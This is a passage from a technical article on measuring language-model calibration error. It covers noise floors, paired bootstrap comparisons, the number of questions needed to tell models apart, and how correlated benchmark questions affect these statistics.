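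Suppose a model is overconfident by about 5 percentage points everywhere, its noise-corrected squared error on 1,000 answers is 0.0025, and the outcomes have a variance of 0.1. After taking square roots, the interval runs from about 2.9 to 6.7 points. The theory requires the gap between confidence and accuracy to change smoothly, the scores to spread over the whole range, and the number of answers in every bin to grow with the sample. Stated confidences that take only a few round values don't meet these conditions, and very skewed scores meet them poorly in small samples.

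### Comparing two models

Kumar and colleagues point out that noise can inflate the binned errors of two models by different amounts, so a difference in ECE may reflect only a difference in noise. Subtracting the noise from each estimate, or reporting each model's simulated noise floor, makes the comparison fairer.

If both models answered the same questions, the evaluator should also keep the answers paired. In a paired bootstrap, each resample contains the same questions for both models, and the evaluator recomputes both errors and their difference. Suppose each error has a standard deviation of 0.010 and the two have a correlation of 0.6 because the same hard questions affect both. The difference then has a standard deviation of 0.009, compared with 0.014 if the models had answered separate sets of questions.

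Kong and colleagues measured how many labelled questions it takes to tell which of two models has the lower ECE. They compared base models with their instruction-trained versions on random subsets of three benchmarks, using ten equal-width bins. They looked for the smallest subset size at which the base model had the lower ECE in at least 97.5 percent of subsets.

| Model | MMLU | MMLU-Redux | CommonsenseQA |
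|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48 | 49 | 78 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 75 | 126 | 750 |
| Qwen3-8B | 110 | 159 | 197 |

Large differences take few questions to detect. On MMLU-Redux, the two versions of Llama had errors of 0.02 and 0.25, and about 50 questions were enough to distinguish them. On CommonsenseQA, the versions of Ministral had errors of 0.13 and 0.17, and 500 questions were too few. The figure of 750 is optimistic because the subsets came from a validation set of 1,221 questions and overlapped. With new questions each time, the requirement would be between about 850 and 1,950 questions.

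Many changes that researchers want to measure are smaller than that. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) examines how calibration changes after quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits. Of 80 changes in ECE, only 11 had a 95 percent bootstrap interval that excluded zero, and about four would do so by chance if the intervals were accurate. Rerunning the evaluation changed the ECE by 0.0035 on average, so most of the uncertainty comes from the limited number of questions rather than differences between runs.

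Standard tools for paired comparison work on averages of per-question results. The library *evalci* (2026) includes a test that randomly flips the sign of the difference between two models on each question and counts how often the resulting average is at least as large as the observed average. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends the paired bootstrap for graded results. In its simulations, the number of prompts the bootstrap needed was within 4 to 6 percent of the theoretical figure.

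Both methods work for the Brier score because it is an average over questions. They do not apply directly to binned ECE or the cumulative range, where one answer's contribution depends on the others. For these measures, an evaluator can repeatedly swap the two models' scores and outcomes on randomly chosen questions and recompute both calibration errors. But this tests whether the models are interchangeable, so a difference in accuracy could also affect the result.

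### Questions that are not independent

All the noise floors above assume independent outcomes, and Tygert explicitly leaves dependence aside. Benchmarks often break this assumption by asking several questions about one passage or testing many versions of a model on the same questions. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) combines results from several checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages). It draws one sequence of questions for each of its 10,000 resamples and uses it for every checkpoint, because treating the answers as independent would exaggerate statistical significance.

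Dependence between questions can affect cumulative measures more than binned ones. Suppose a test has 500 questions, five for each of 100 passages, and the errors within a passage have a correlation of 0.2. The end point of the cumulative plot has 1.8 times the variance it would with independent questions, so its standard deviation is 34 percent higher. If the scores within a passage are unrelated and there are ten bins, two questions about the same passage rarely fall in the same bin, so the noise floor of binned ECE rises by only about 4 percent.

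The standard P-values for the cumulative range would therefore give too many false alarms on such a test, and simulating independent outcomes from the scores would not fix this. The evaluator could simulate correlated outcomes within each passage, which requires an estimate of the correlation, or bootstrap whole passages instead of single questions. The bootstrap accounts for the dependence but still inflates small errors.
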